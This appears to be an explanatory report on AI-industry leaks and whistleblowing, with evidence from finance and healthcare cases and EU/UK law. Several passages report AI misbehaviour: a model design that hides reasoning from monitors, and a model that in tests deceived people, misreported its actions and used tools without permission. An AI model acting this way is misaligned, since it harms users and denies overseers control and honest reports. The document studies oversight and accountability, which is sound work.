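On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what the company's AI assistant and chatbots could say. The 200-page document, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", circulated among the staff who built and trained Meta's AI products, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. One rule read: "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." According to Global News, which carried the Reuters story, the rules also let the chatbots give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

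Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that the company also removed passages after Reuters asked about them. Reuters did not name its source, who was most likely someone who worked at or for Meta, though internal papers also come out in lawsuits.

Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the next day. He told the company to preserve its records and produce documents so that Congress could investigate, and complained that Meta had retracted the rules only once they came to light (Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). Senator Edward Markey also sent a letter, citing the Reuters article. He had already written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, nearly two years before the leak.

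In September 2025, the month after the story, the FTC sent orders to several makers of companion chatbots. The subject and timing are consistent with the leak having prompted the inquiry, but the orders went to more than one company, and Markey's earlier letter shows that officials had worried about the subject for some time. The leak probably made the inquiry more urgent but may not have started it.

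The document proved what Meta allowed, but it did not show how often a chatbot had behaved that way, and eWeek notes that an "acceptable" answer was not necessarily a preferred one. These limits seem to have mattered little to the senators, who could object to the rule itself.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the chats, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. The company closed the account but did not call the police. On 10 February 2026, the same user became the prime suspect in a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

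The Wall Street Journal reported the internal discussion later that month. It attributed the account to people familiar with the matter, according to Heise's *Rampage in Canada*. These sources may have been OpenAI staff, who would know best what colleagues had discussed, or lawyers or police. OpenAI confirmed the main facts and told the Journal that the chats had shown no "credible and imminent threat" to other people's safety.

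Retellings differ on who decided against calling the police, which matters for blame. The Decoder's summary attributes the decision to management, while Fortune (2026) attributes it to the group of employees.

Canada's federal government raised its concerns with OpenAI the same week that the company replied publicly, on 26 February, 16 days after the shooting. OpenAI said it had since changed its policy and would now refer messages like the shooter's to the police, and it promised further steps to satisfy the government, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). In April, Sam Altman apologised to the town in a letter to its local newspaper.

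Ministers would probably have questioned OpenAI anyway once they learned that the suspect had used ChatGPT in this way. The leak also revealed that staff had considered a warning but nobody had sent one, which is harder for a company to explain than a failure to notice. The government's response counts as attention on the five-step scale, and the change that followed was in company policy.

Confidential reporting also had an advantage over going to the press in this case. An employee who disagreed with the decision in June 2025 could have called the police herself, eight months before the attack, though nobody can know whether they would have acted. Giving the chats to a reporter then would have exposed the private messages of someone who had not attacked anyone, and a careful editor might well have refused to print them.

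### A model whose reasoning is harder to read

On 1 September 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of the model's thinking.

Current AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Safety staff read it to find out why a model did something. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains how Astra differs from conventional models. A conventional model passes information through its layers once for each word or part of a word it writes. Astra sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it can use the same layers twice before writing anything. If the design works well, a model with 100 layers might reason nearly as well as one with 200. The design also means that more of the model's reasoning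 happens where nobody can read it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". He said the number of steps OpenAI's current models take before each piece of output is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. But OpenAI's safety document for Astra describes "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its chain of thought. One independent test put Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a notepad at 8.6 times those of the next best model. The report's central claim therefore seems right, though Pachocki may also be right that the design is less extreme than some readers assumed.

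OpenAI treated the story as a leak and within weeks opened the investigation that led to the dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. All three deny being the source, as does Ryan Greenblatt, whom investigators suspected, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story published in Hindustan Times. The source is still unknown.

The clearest official reaction came from the European Commission, which asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that are harder to monitor. Because of the story, the issue now concerned a product that Europeans could use.

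Another Astra story was probably not a leak, though it looks like one. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests the model deceived people more than its predecessor did and sometimes did not report its actions truthfully. It also went ahead with tasks and used outside tools without asking the user's permission. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained this on the record, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Staff may have told the newspaper first, but the published account came from the company.

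The story also can't be credited with the official action taken around the same time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI in June, and that a Senate subcommittee had already scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for that week. On the day of the story, Uthmeier requested an injunction to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, but his request cited an earlier press report.

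### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published its story about Anthropic's draft on 16 October 2026. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had given the text to a small number of congressional offices and a version had then reached the press. Someone in Congress could have leaked it as easily as someone at Anthropic, so it does not count here as a staff disclosure.

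The draft would have allowed the federal government to stop a company from training, releasing or internally using a model. A case would run roughly as follows:

1. An independent evaluator finds an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The evaluator must be registered with the Commerce Department, and the company may pay for the work. It has 72 hours after finishing its assessment to report the risk.
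2. The Commerce Secretary personally approves a detailed case. It must explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe of the size SB 53 describes and why no milder measure would prevent it.
3. The department takes the case to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge decides it afresh, without deferring to the department, and considers the harm that an order would do to the developer.
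4. To renew an order after its 45 days, the government has to prove the whole case again.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would also bar every other federal agency and official from halting a model independently. Wiblin thinks the White House would keep existing tools such as export controls, which took Fable 5 offline in June. He also doubts that a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction next year would meet the draft's requirement of a "present or impending" danger.

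An insider would have trouble helping the government meet this standard. An engineer who can prove that her company no longer monitors its agents properly has shown that something could go badly wrong, but not how or when.

States could also no longer require developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. Cimino said the text leaves whistleblower laws to the states. An employee in California would keep her protection, but she would have to point to a breach of the new federal duties rather than of SB 53, as she can now.

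Another clause lists powers that states would give up, including the power to suspend a model, by statute or court order, when catastrophe is imminent. Wiblin points out that the clause isn't attached to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so it has no effect as written. If it were attached, as Anthropic may have intended, a request like Uthmeier's would probably become impossible once the bill passed. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes much the same case.

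The strict limits have a reasonable defence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted at length in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought it might make sense to limit emergency powers if one does not trust the president to use them responsibly. Anthropic has particular reason for distrust after its conflicts with the administration earlier in the year. Wiblin accepts this but proposes the simple remedy of letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so that stopping a dangerous model doesn't depend on one cabinet secretary.

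Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman, criticised the draft within a day, noting that it was weaker than the framework Anthropic had published in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the framework opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed something at least as strong. Anyone could now compare the two texts. Senator Wiener said the proposal did too little for public safety. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, criticised it as too strict, because its lower threshold for what counts as a frontier model could cover start-ups.

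On 18 October, two days after the story, Cimino promised to revise the wording on state law, which he called insufficiently precise. He also said Anthropic would reconsider the risk thresholds and propose rules to keep companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on the blog thezvi, called these marginal repairs. Wiblin noted that the company had still not offered to let states halt training themselves. No government had acted on the leak, but Anthropic had begun to revise its proposal to Congress.

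### Which leaks reached governments

| Story | Identifiable victims | Law officials could already use | Text to quote | First official response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Children, as a group | FTC's consumer powers | Yes | Hawley's letter, 1 day | Meta removed passages, FTC orders perhaps linked |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Yes | None evident | Very little | Canadian government's concerns, within 16 days of the shooting | OpenAI changed its policy on alerting police |
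| Astra's reasoning, September 2026 | No | EU AI Act | No | European Commission's question, some weeks | OpenAI's leak investigation |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | No | Does not apply | Yes | Bores's criticism, 1 day | Anthropic began revising the draft |

National politicians quickly got involved in both stories that had victims. A senator can explain in one sentence why a company should not let its chatbot flirt with children, but would need several paragraphs to explain why looped layers are dangerous, and looped layers have not hurt anyone yet.

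Documents that reporters can quote seem to influence mainly companies. Meta deleted its rules after Reuters asked about them, Anthropic promised changes within two days, and in 2024 OpenAI withdrew its threat to departing staff within a week of the Vox stories. In each case the reporter had the company's own words. By contrast, Pachocki could call a report about Astra's design "confused" because outsiders had no document to check it against.

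Existing law matters when an official wants to do more than complain. The Commission could ask about Astra because the AI Act gave it the power to question developers, even though nobody had been hurt. The FTC could send orders about chatbots under powers it already had. Where no law applied, as in Tumbler Ridge, the government could only press OpenAI to change its own policy.

Four cases are too few to settle this, and press coverage biases the sample. Editors prefer stories with victims and give them more space, so a leak about children would have spread further than one about model design even if officials had been equally concerned about both.

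### What leaks cost

An insider can share only what she has seen, and she chooses how much of it to share. A reporter may confirm that a document is genuine without learning that the company has since replaced it. Anthropic said that its leaked draft left out things it would like Congress to pass, partly because some ideas were too new to put into legal language. Readers of the leaked copy couldn't have known that, and they had to guess whether the unattached clause on state powers was a drafting mistake or a plan.

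The technical details that make a warning credible can be dangerous to publish. Every rival can learn from a story about Astra's design that looping layers works. Pachocki said that he worried about setting off an industry-wide race towards models nobody can monitor, and an accurate leak about such a model could help start one. It can also be dangerous to publish a method for getting past a model's safeguards or a weakness in how a company guards its weights. An authority can use such details and keep them secret. A reporter can leave hazardous details out of the story, but she first has to recognise them, and she may have no engineer to ask.

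Leaks also make companies more secretive, which harms colleagues who leaked nothing. After the three dismissals, OpenAI assured its staff that they could still raise concerns. Understanding AI points out that this may not help, because a company that had punished staff for raising concerns would have reason to deny it, so employees can't tell an honest denial from a false one.

Companies have other reasons to guard their designs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, police had arrested a man weeks before the dismissals for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. Secrecy has not increased everywhere, though. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, and OpenAI said it had run a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research. METR said OpenAI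 had redacted some of what METR could publish.

Anthropic told its employees that they should share information with METR, but excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. An evaluator could therefore work inside the company for months without learning whether Anthropic's next model loops its layers, unless the company disclosed this or an employee broke the rule.

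## What larger samples from other industries show

So few AI insiders have come forward since 2024 that one unusual case can change the conclusions drawn from them. Banks, drug companies, power stations and intelligence agencies have had whistleblowers for much longer, and researchers have collected those cases in larger numbers. The researchers below counted whom insiders told, who first exposed a fraud, and how enforcement cases ended with and without a whistleblower. None of them set out to compare confidential reports with public disclosures as ways to make a government act.

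### Thirty whistleblowers, 1978 to 2020

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. The researchers typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on a case, reading interviews, news reports and academic papers to fill in 58 fields. They gave a range where they couldn't find an answer. For example, they reported that 50 to 67 per cent of the whistleblowers had a postgraduate degree, because 15 of the 30 had one and another five might have.

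At least two-thirds of the 30 made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and at least 77 per cent reported while they still worked at the organisation. Half first told someone inside it, and the other half went straight to an outsider. By their last report, at least 83 per cent were telling an outsider. Many therefore took their reports further from the organisation as earlier ones failed. Jacob Coxon similarly took his concerns to his bosses at Anthropic before he posted them on X.

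Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped the careers of 17 to 30 per cent, including Erin Brockovich, who exposed water pollution by a Californian utility and received $2.5 million from the settlement.

These figures can't show whether regulators or newspapers are more likely to act on a report, because Beri and Baker's totals don't separate the two. Their sample also includes only people whose reports had some effect, since lists of notable whistleblowers leave out those whom everyone ignored. Choosing famous cases distorts the figures on anonymity too. Only four of the 30 sought it, and all four gave their material to journalists or to WikiLeaks. An engineer whose anonymous letter led a regulator to fix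 a problem quietly would never have made the lists. Beri and Baker acknowledge the bias towards successful and famous cases.

They make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI companies:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of any penalty, as the SEC does.
2. Set penalties high enough to cancel out what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Forbid retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban before anyone complains.
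4. Offer witness protection to people who receive threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous reports, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with good cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports well.
8. Publicise the office through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust by showing that the office works, for instance through public endorsements.
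10. Offer advice to people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

The evidence for these recommendations varies. Money was a motive in only 27 per cent of the cases, but only four of the 30 used a formal process that could have paid them, so the paper relies mostly on experiments and economic theory for the first recommendation. The sample offers little direct support for anonymity, because hardly anyone asked for it. The case for a well-staffed office is stronger. At least 40 per cent of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their reports, and the paper cites a legal scholar's complaint that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year.

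The first two recommendations depend on each other. SB 53's highest penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30 per cent share would be $300,000, a small sum for someone who risks a career at a leading lab. The same share of a €300 million fine under the EU AI Act would be €90 million. Beri and Baker add that a reward must be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise a company and an employee could break the law together, report it, and split the profit.

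### Who exposes corporate fraud

Unlike Beri and Baker, who started with whistleblowers, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with frauds and traced who exposed them. The sample in their paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, therefore doesn't depend on whether a whistleblower became famous. They took shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, excluding suits that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million. After further filtering they had 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom, and they read about 800 news articles on each.

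In about 30 per cent of cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Outsiders and individual employees exposed the other 152. Employees exposed 17 per cent of these, the media 13 per cent, and industry regulators another 13 per cent. The SEC, whose job is to police securities fraud, exposed 7 per cent. Giving more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements raises the media's share to 24 per cent.

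The strength of this evidence for publicity, at least in big cases, depends on how the researchers assigned credit. They credited the press only when a story named no source for its information, not even an anonymous employee. They concede that an employee may have secretly tipped off whoever they credited. If an accountant leaked a fraud to a reporter, they could therefore have credited the newspaper, and if she reported it confidentially to a regulator, they could have credited the regulator. Employees probably started more than 17 per cent of the cases, and nobody can tell how many of the hidden tips went to reporters and how many to officials.

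Dyck and colleagues were equally strict about timing. They credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the Enron whistleblower, because the scandal was already coming out when her information appeared.

Among employees in the study whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, against 14 per cent elsewhere. The researchers attribute the difference to healthcare companies doing a lot of business with the US government, because the False Claims Act gives people who report fraud against the government 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Whistleblowers in three settled cases in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though such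 suits could take five or ten years.

Job protection had no visible effect. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened it, employees' share of exposures fell from 18 to 13 per cent. But auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent at the same time, so employees' share could have fallen even if just as many of them had come forward. Still, these figures don't suggest that protection alone will bring many people forward, and California and New York currently offer AI staff protection without a reward.

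Both the press and industry regulators did better than the SEC at exposing fraud, for different reasons. A regulator who inspects a drug company for other purposes may find a fraud along the way. Newspapers chose big targets, and the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times published 10 of the 11 exposures credited to daily newspapers. An insider with a story about a little-known AI company may have trouble interesting either paper.

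### Do whistleblowers change the outcome?

Dyck and colleagues measured exposure, which can happen without any government action. Call, Martin and colleagues (2015) studied punishment in *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, which covers 1,133 actions that the SEC and the Department of Justice brought over false financial reporting between 1978 and 2012. At least one whistleblower was involved in 145 of them.

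The researchers adjusted for the company's size, the seriousness and length of the violation, and the company's cooperation, among other things. In cases with a whistleblower, companies paid on average $77 million more in penalties and their employees $39 million more. Prison sentences were nearly 22 months longer. The cases also took about ten months, or 10.9 per cent, longer. This implies that a case without a whistleblower typically took between seven and eight years, if the count starts when the violation began.

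The journal version, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, covers enforcement actions since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It draws partly on 934 employee complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that handles retaliation claims under the act. It also links whistleblowers to higher penalties and longer prison sentences, and adds the finding that regulators opened proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved.

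Whistleblowers can show investigators what documents to ask for, which would explain all of this. But they may also come forward more often in cases that are worse in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The 2015 study used a second statistical method to address this and got similar results, though no method can fully rule it out.

For an AI insider, the more important limit is that both studies include only cases that had already reached enforcement. They link whistleblowers to harsher outcomes once a government has decided to act, but they can't show how often a report prompts that decision. The finding is still useful to someone at OpenAI in late 2026, when the FTC and several state attorneys general already have inquiries or lawsuits open. If the pattern holds outside finance, that person's evidence would help most in one of those proceedings.

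### What the SEC's yearly figures measure

The SEC publishes more about its tips than any authority that deals with AI. In the financial year that ended on 30 September 2026, it received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The SEC (2026) brought 348 enforcement actions that year, 235 of them standalone cases. The rest were 66 cases about overdue company filings and 47 proceedings to bar or suspend people after a conviction, injunction or similar order, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026).

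| Financial year | Tips | People given awards | Total awards | Enforcement actions of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | Over $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | 48 | Over $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | 65 | Over $158 million | 348 |

Most of these enforcement actions did not lead to an award. In 2025, awards came from 31 actions, according to *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), a statement from Phillips and Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

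Dividing the 65 people by the 26,000 tips gives one award for every 400 tips. An insider might take that as her chance of getting the SEC to act, but it measures something else:

- The awards and the tips belong to different years. The SEC pays only after it has investigated, won or settled the case and collected the money, so most people who received awards in 2026 had probably written to it years earlier.
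- A tip can lead to a penalty that is too small to qualify for an award.
- The SEC also turns down people who claim a share of a successful case. It denied awards to 275 claimants in 2025, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026).
- A few people send a great many tips. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2024) notes that two individuals sent over 14,000 of the tips in 2024. Without them, that year's ratio improves from one award in about 530 tips to one in about 230.

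Lawyers for whistleblowers say AI is causing a surge of tips (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*), so automated writing may distort the count further.

Most of these problems make a well-documented tip from an insider look less promising than it is. One makes tips look more effective than they are, because the SEC would have brought some of the cases without them. Measuring the real success rate would require tracking all the tips from one year until the SEC had closed every resulting case, and counting inquiries as well as penalties. The California attorney general's yearly totals of reports from AI staff, due from 2027, won't show how often reports lead to action either, unless his office also publishes what it did with them.

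The table also shows that a tip's chance of success depends on how willing the agency is to bring cases. Tips have stayed roughly level since 2024, while enforcement actions have fallen by 40 per cent. National Law Review puts the total at its lowest in more than three decades. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, says that the numbers of cases and penalties are important but "not the only or most telling measures". Bringing fewer but more serious cases may be a reasonable choice. But a whistleblower with a small or unusual complaint, such as the 2024 one about OpenAI's exit agreements, probably has a worse chance than she would have had three years ago.

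### Theranos and Madoff

Theranos, a Californian company, claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Erika Cheung had worked in its laboratory and seen the machines fail quality checks. In September 2015, more than a year after she left, she wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies clinical laboratories. Inspectors arrived the same month.

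The Wall Street Journal published its first story on Theranos's technology in October, with Cheung among its sources. In January 2016 CMS told the company that conditions in its laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. In July CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, from owning or running a laboratory for two years. For an AI lab, this would be close to a halt of release, the last of the five steps.

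The inspectors came before the article was published, so the article can't have prompted the inspection. The article probably made it harder for CMS to settle for a mild remedy, and Theranos's patients and business partners learned of the problem months before the agency announced a penalty.

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying old clients with new clients' money. Harry Markopolos, an analyst who had worked for a rival firm, concluded that Madoff's reported returns were impossible. He reported this to the SEC five times, starting in May 2000. Call and colleagues quote his complaint that "no one would listen until it was far too late". The scheme collapsed in December 2008, when clients asked for more money than Madoff had and he confessed.

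The confidential route was not solely to blame for this. Barron's, a financial weekly, published its own doubts about Madoff's returns in 2001, and that changed nothing either. The SEC looked into Madoff more than once, but its inspector general later found that staff had never checked with an independent party whether his trades had taken place. Such a check would have exposed him almost at once.

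Both agencies had a law to enforce, staff who could demand records, and a violation they could prove. CMS's inspectors knew how a laboratory should be run and checked the records themselves, while the SEC's staff relied too much on what a respected financier told them. Cheung could describe what had happened on particular machines, whereas Markopolos had to argue from outside that the numbers made no sense. Beri and Baker count him as one of only two people in their sample who were certainly not insiders.

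An AI safety researcher can usually offer Cheung's kind of evidence. Its success depends on whether the recipient can check it without taking the company's word, so it helps to name the log file, the date and the people who saw it.

### What carries over to AI

Insiders learn of wrongdoing easily through their ordinary work, and this is the finding that carries over best to AI. Dyck and colleagues estimated that people with direct access to inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, although the difference disappeared when they gave more weight to the largest cases. Staff at an AI company who read test logs all day have the same advantage over any official. The high rate of retaliation probably carries over too. Beri and Baker expect the social consequences to be especially severe in AI because the industry is so close-knit.

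The legal setting differs more. CMS could revoke a certificate that Theranos needed to test patients' blood. American AI companies don't need a certificate to train or release a model, and no American authority routinely inspects how they monitor their agents. The closest equivalent to CMS is the EU AI Office, which can evaluate a model and restrict its sale.

An AI insider may also struggle to show a violation. A laboratory that fails a quality check has failed a test that the whole profession accepts. There is no such test for whether a company can still read its model's reasoning well enough, and OpenAI has admitted that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The nearest equivalent to a failed quality check is a company breaking a promise in its own safety framework. None of the fraud studies covers an employee who thinks the promises themselves are too weak.

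The studies of fraud also count losses that had already happened. Shareholders sue after the share price falls, so a warning that prevented a fraud would not be in Dyck and colleagues' sample. Many AI warnings are about harm that has not happened yet. The safety violations in Beri and Baker's sample are a better guide to these, but there are only six of them, 20 per cent of the cases.

Financial enforcement is also slow compared with AI development. If an AI case took as long as the typical case in Call and colleagues' 2015 study, a violation that began in 2026 would be settled around 2034, when nobody would still be using the model. An insider who wants to stop a particular release needs an authority that can act before the case is over, such as an attorney general who can ask a judge for an injunction.

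## Combining a confidential report with publicity

An attorney general who could ask a judge to stop a release still has to choose that case over others. An insider can influence that choice by both reporting confidentially and going public. The confidential report gives officials evidence and can show them which law the company may have broken. Publicity gives them a reason to prioritize the case, because reporters and legislators will ask what they are doing about it.

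A confidential report or a public disclosure can fail without the other. Jacob Coxon's resignation alarmed senators but gave them no document to request. The SEC complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements came with documents, but OpenAI had already withdrawn the terms that caused the outcry, so the agency had little reason to hurry. Using both can also fail. The SEC had Harry Markopolos's reports on Bernard Madoff, and Barron's had published its doubts about him, but Madoff continued his fraud for years.

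An employee who plans to do both should normally send the confidential report first, because once a story appears, the company knows that someone has talked and starts looking for her. If the matter involves securities law, writing to the SEC first also gives her Dodd-Frank protection before the company can punish her.

Beri and Baker found that many whistleblowers turn to another recipient when earlier reports fail. An insider who plans the sequence in advance can work out what each recipient needs while she still has access to the evidence.

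### Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook

Frances Haugen worked on misinformation as a product manager at Facebook, now called Meta. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Releases Her 8 Damning SEC Complaints*, she took thousands of internal documents when she left in May 2021. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says a lawyer at Whistleblower Aid, a group that represents whistleblowers, helped her get SEC protection and plan the documents' release. In September and October she gave tens of thousands of pages to the SEC, Congress and The Wall Street Journal.

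The SEC received at least eight complaints in which Haugen's lawyers called her only "our anonymous client" and argued that Facebook had misled investors. For instance, they said it had lied about its handling of hate speech, citing an internal study which found that it acted against only about 2 per cent of such speech. *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC* (Popovich, 2022) reports that she filed two more complaints in early 2022.

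Commentators disagreed about how much the SEC could do with Haugen's complaints. Just Security, a law and policy site, suggested that Facebook might have more to fear from the SEC than from Congress. A commentator for Thomson Reuters read the redacted copies that Haugen had given Congress and doubted that they showed securities fraud. Axios' *New complaints unlikely to hobble Facebook* (2021) predicted that even a finding against Facebook would not change the company drastically. No SEC penalty based on her complaints is publicly known.

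The Journal published a series based on the documents while Haugen was still anonymous. In early October she gave her name in a television interview and testified to Congress the same week. The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021) observed that few leakers manage to go public calmly after sharing documents with journalists.

State attorneys general produced the largest result. On 18 November 2021 they announced an investigation into whether Meta had broken consumer law by promoting Instagram to young people despite known harms. Tennessee's attorney general, Herbert Slatery, said that "Meta's own documents" showed the company knew the risks, and he also mentioned media accounts and congressional testimony (Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *AG Slatery Leads Nationwide Investigation Into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (2021)).

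Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the company settled in August 2026, a week into the first trial. It agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years, cap the time children can spend on its platforms and let an independent auditor check its safety features. Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of this only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures and pay the same amount between them. If it pays the full sum, the average yearly payment will be less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue.

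Congress heard the witness but has not passed the Kids Online Safety Act, the main federal bill on the subject. One version won 91 votes in the Senate (CBS News, *Fears about kids' online safety unite Democrats and Republicans*). The House passed a weaker text in June 2026, and Senator Rand Paul blocked the Senate's bill on 30 September (Biometric Update, *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*). In early November the bill was still not law, and the Meta settlement still needed a court's approval (Biometric Update, *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*).

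On the five-step scale, the states' investigation was a formal inquiry, and the settlement will be a constraint on one company if the court approves it. Publicity fairly clearly contributed, since Slatery cited it. The effect of the confidential reports is harder to establish. According to WRAL TechWire, Facebook told shareholders that government investigations over Haugen's allegations had begun in September 2021, but she was giving documents to both the Journal and the SEC around then, so the effects of the two can't be separated by date. Her lawyers may also have given documents directly to the states.

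Haugen's material was easier to publish than much of what an AI safety researcher knows, because research on how Instagram affects teenagers doesn't teach anyone how to cause harm. Facebook's shares were also publicly traded, which gave the SEC a clear interest. The result took nearly five years, and a lab employee worried about next month's release can't wait that long, though she can copy Haugen's preparation. Haugen is now working on an initiative to help future whistleblowers, according to WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026).

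### When European and British law protect going public

American whistleblower statutes mostly do not cover disclosures to the press. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects public disclosure under conditions set out in Article 15. The UK's *Employment Rights Act 1996* has two sets of conditions for protecting public disclosure, one of which, section 43H, is for the most serious cases.

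| | EU, Article 15 | UK, section 43G | UK, section 43H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must she report elsewhere first? | Yes, to an authority, unless there is an imminent or manifest danger, a risk of retaliation or little prospect of a remedy | Usually, to her employer or a prescribed person, unless she reasonably fears punishment or, where no regulator is prescribed, destruction of evidence | No |
| How long must she wait? | Three months, or six in justified cases | No fixed period | Not at all |
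| What must it be about? | A breach of EU law in a covered field | Crime, breach of a legal duty, danger to health or safety and some other wrongs | The same, if "exceptionally serious" |
| May she do it for personal gain? | Not addressed in the article | No | No |
| Must going public be reasonable overall? | No separate test | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an engineer in Paris writes to a French authority on 1 March with evidence that her company has broken the EU's AI Act. The authority normally has to acknowledge her report within seven days. By early June, or by September if it can justify the delay, it must tell her what it has done or plans to do, and why. If the deadline passes without "appropriate action", she can go to a newspaper and keep her whistleblower protection.

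The directive does not define "appropriate". An authority has probably done enough if it tells her in May that it has opened an inquiry, even if the model is still on sale. Just thanking her for her concern probably isn't enough, but she would find out whether a court agreed only after her employer had punished her.

The EU AI Office promises to answer reports on the same timetable. Article 6 protects people who report to EU bodies in the same way as people who report to national authorities. A report to the AI Office therefore probably starts the same time limit, although this is not explicit in Article 15.

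An insider can go public without waiting in an emergency, if she reasonably expects the damage to be irreversible, or if the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach. The directive's examples of an authority being unlikely to act are destroyed evidence and collusion between the authority and the company, so an insider who went public because the authority had no engineers would be taking a risk.

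If an employee meets the conditions for protection and the company then dismisses her, the company has to prove it had a justified reason. She isn't liable for revealing trade secrets if she reasonably believed this was necessary to expose the breach, so she has good reason to publish only the documents that prove the breach.

The British tests are stricter in several ways. Under section 43G, a tribunal considers how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing, and what the earlier recipient did or should have done. It also considers whether the worker broke a duty of confidence that her employer owed to someone else, such as a customer. There is no fixed deadline, so she has to guess how long a wait is reasonable. If she sells her story to a newspaper, she will probably lose protection, even if the story is accurate.

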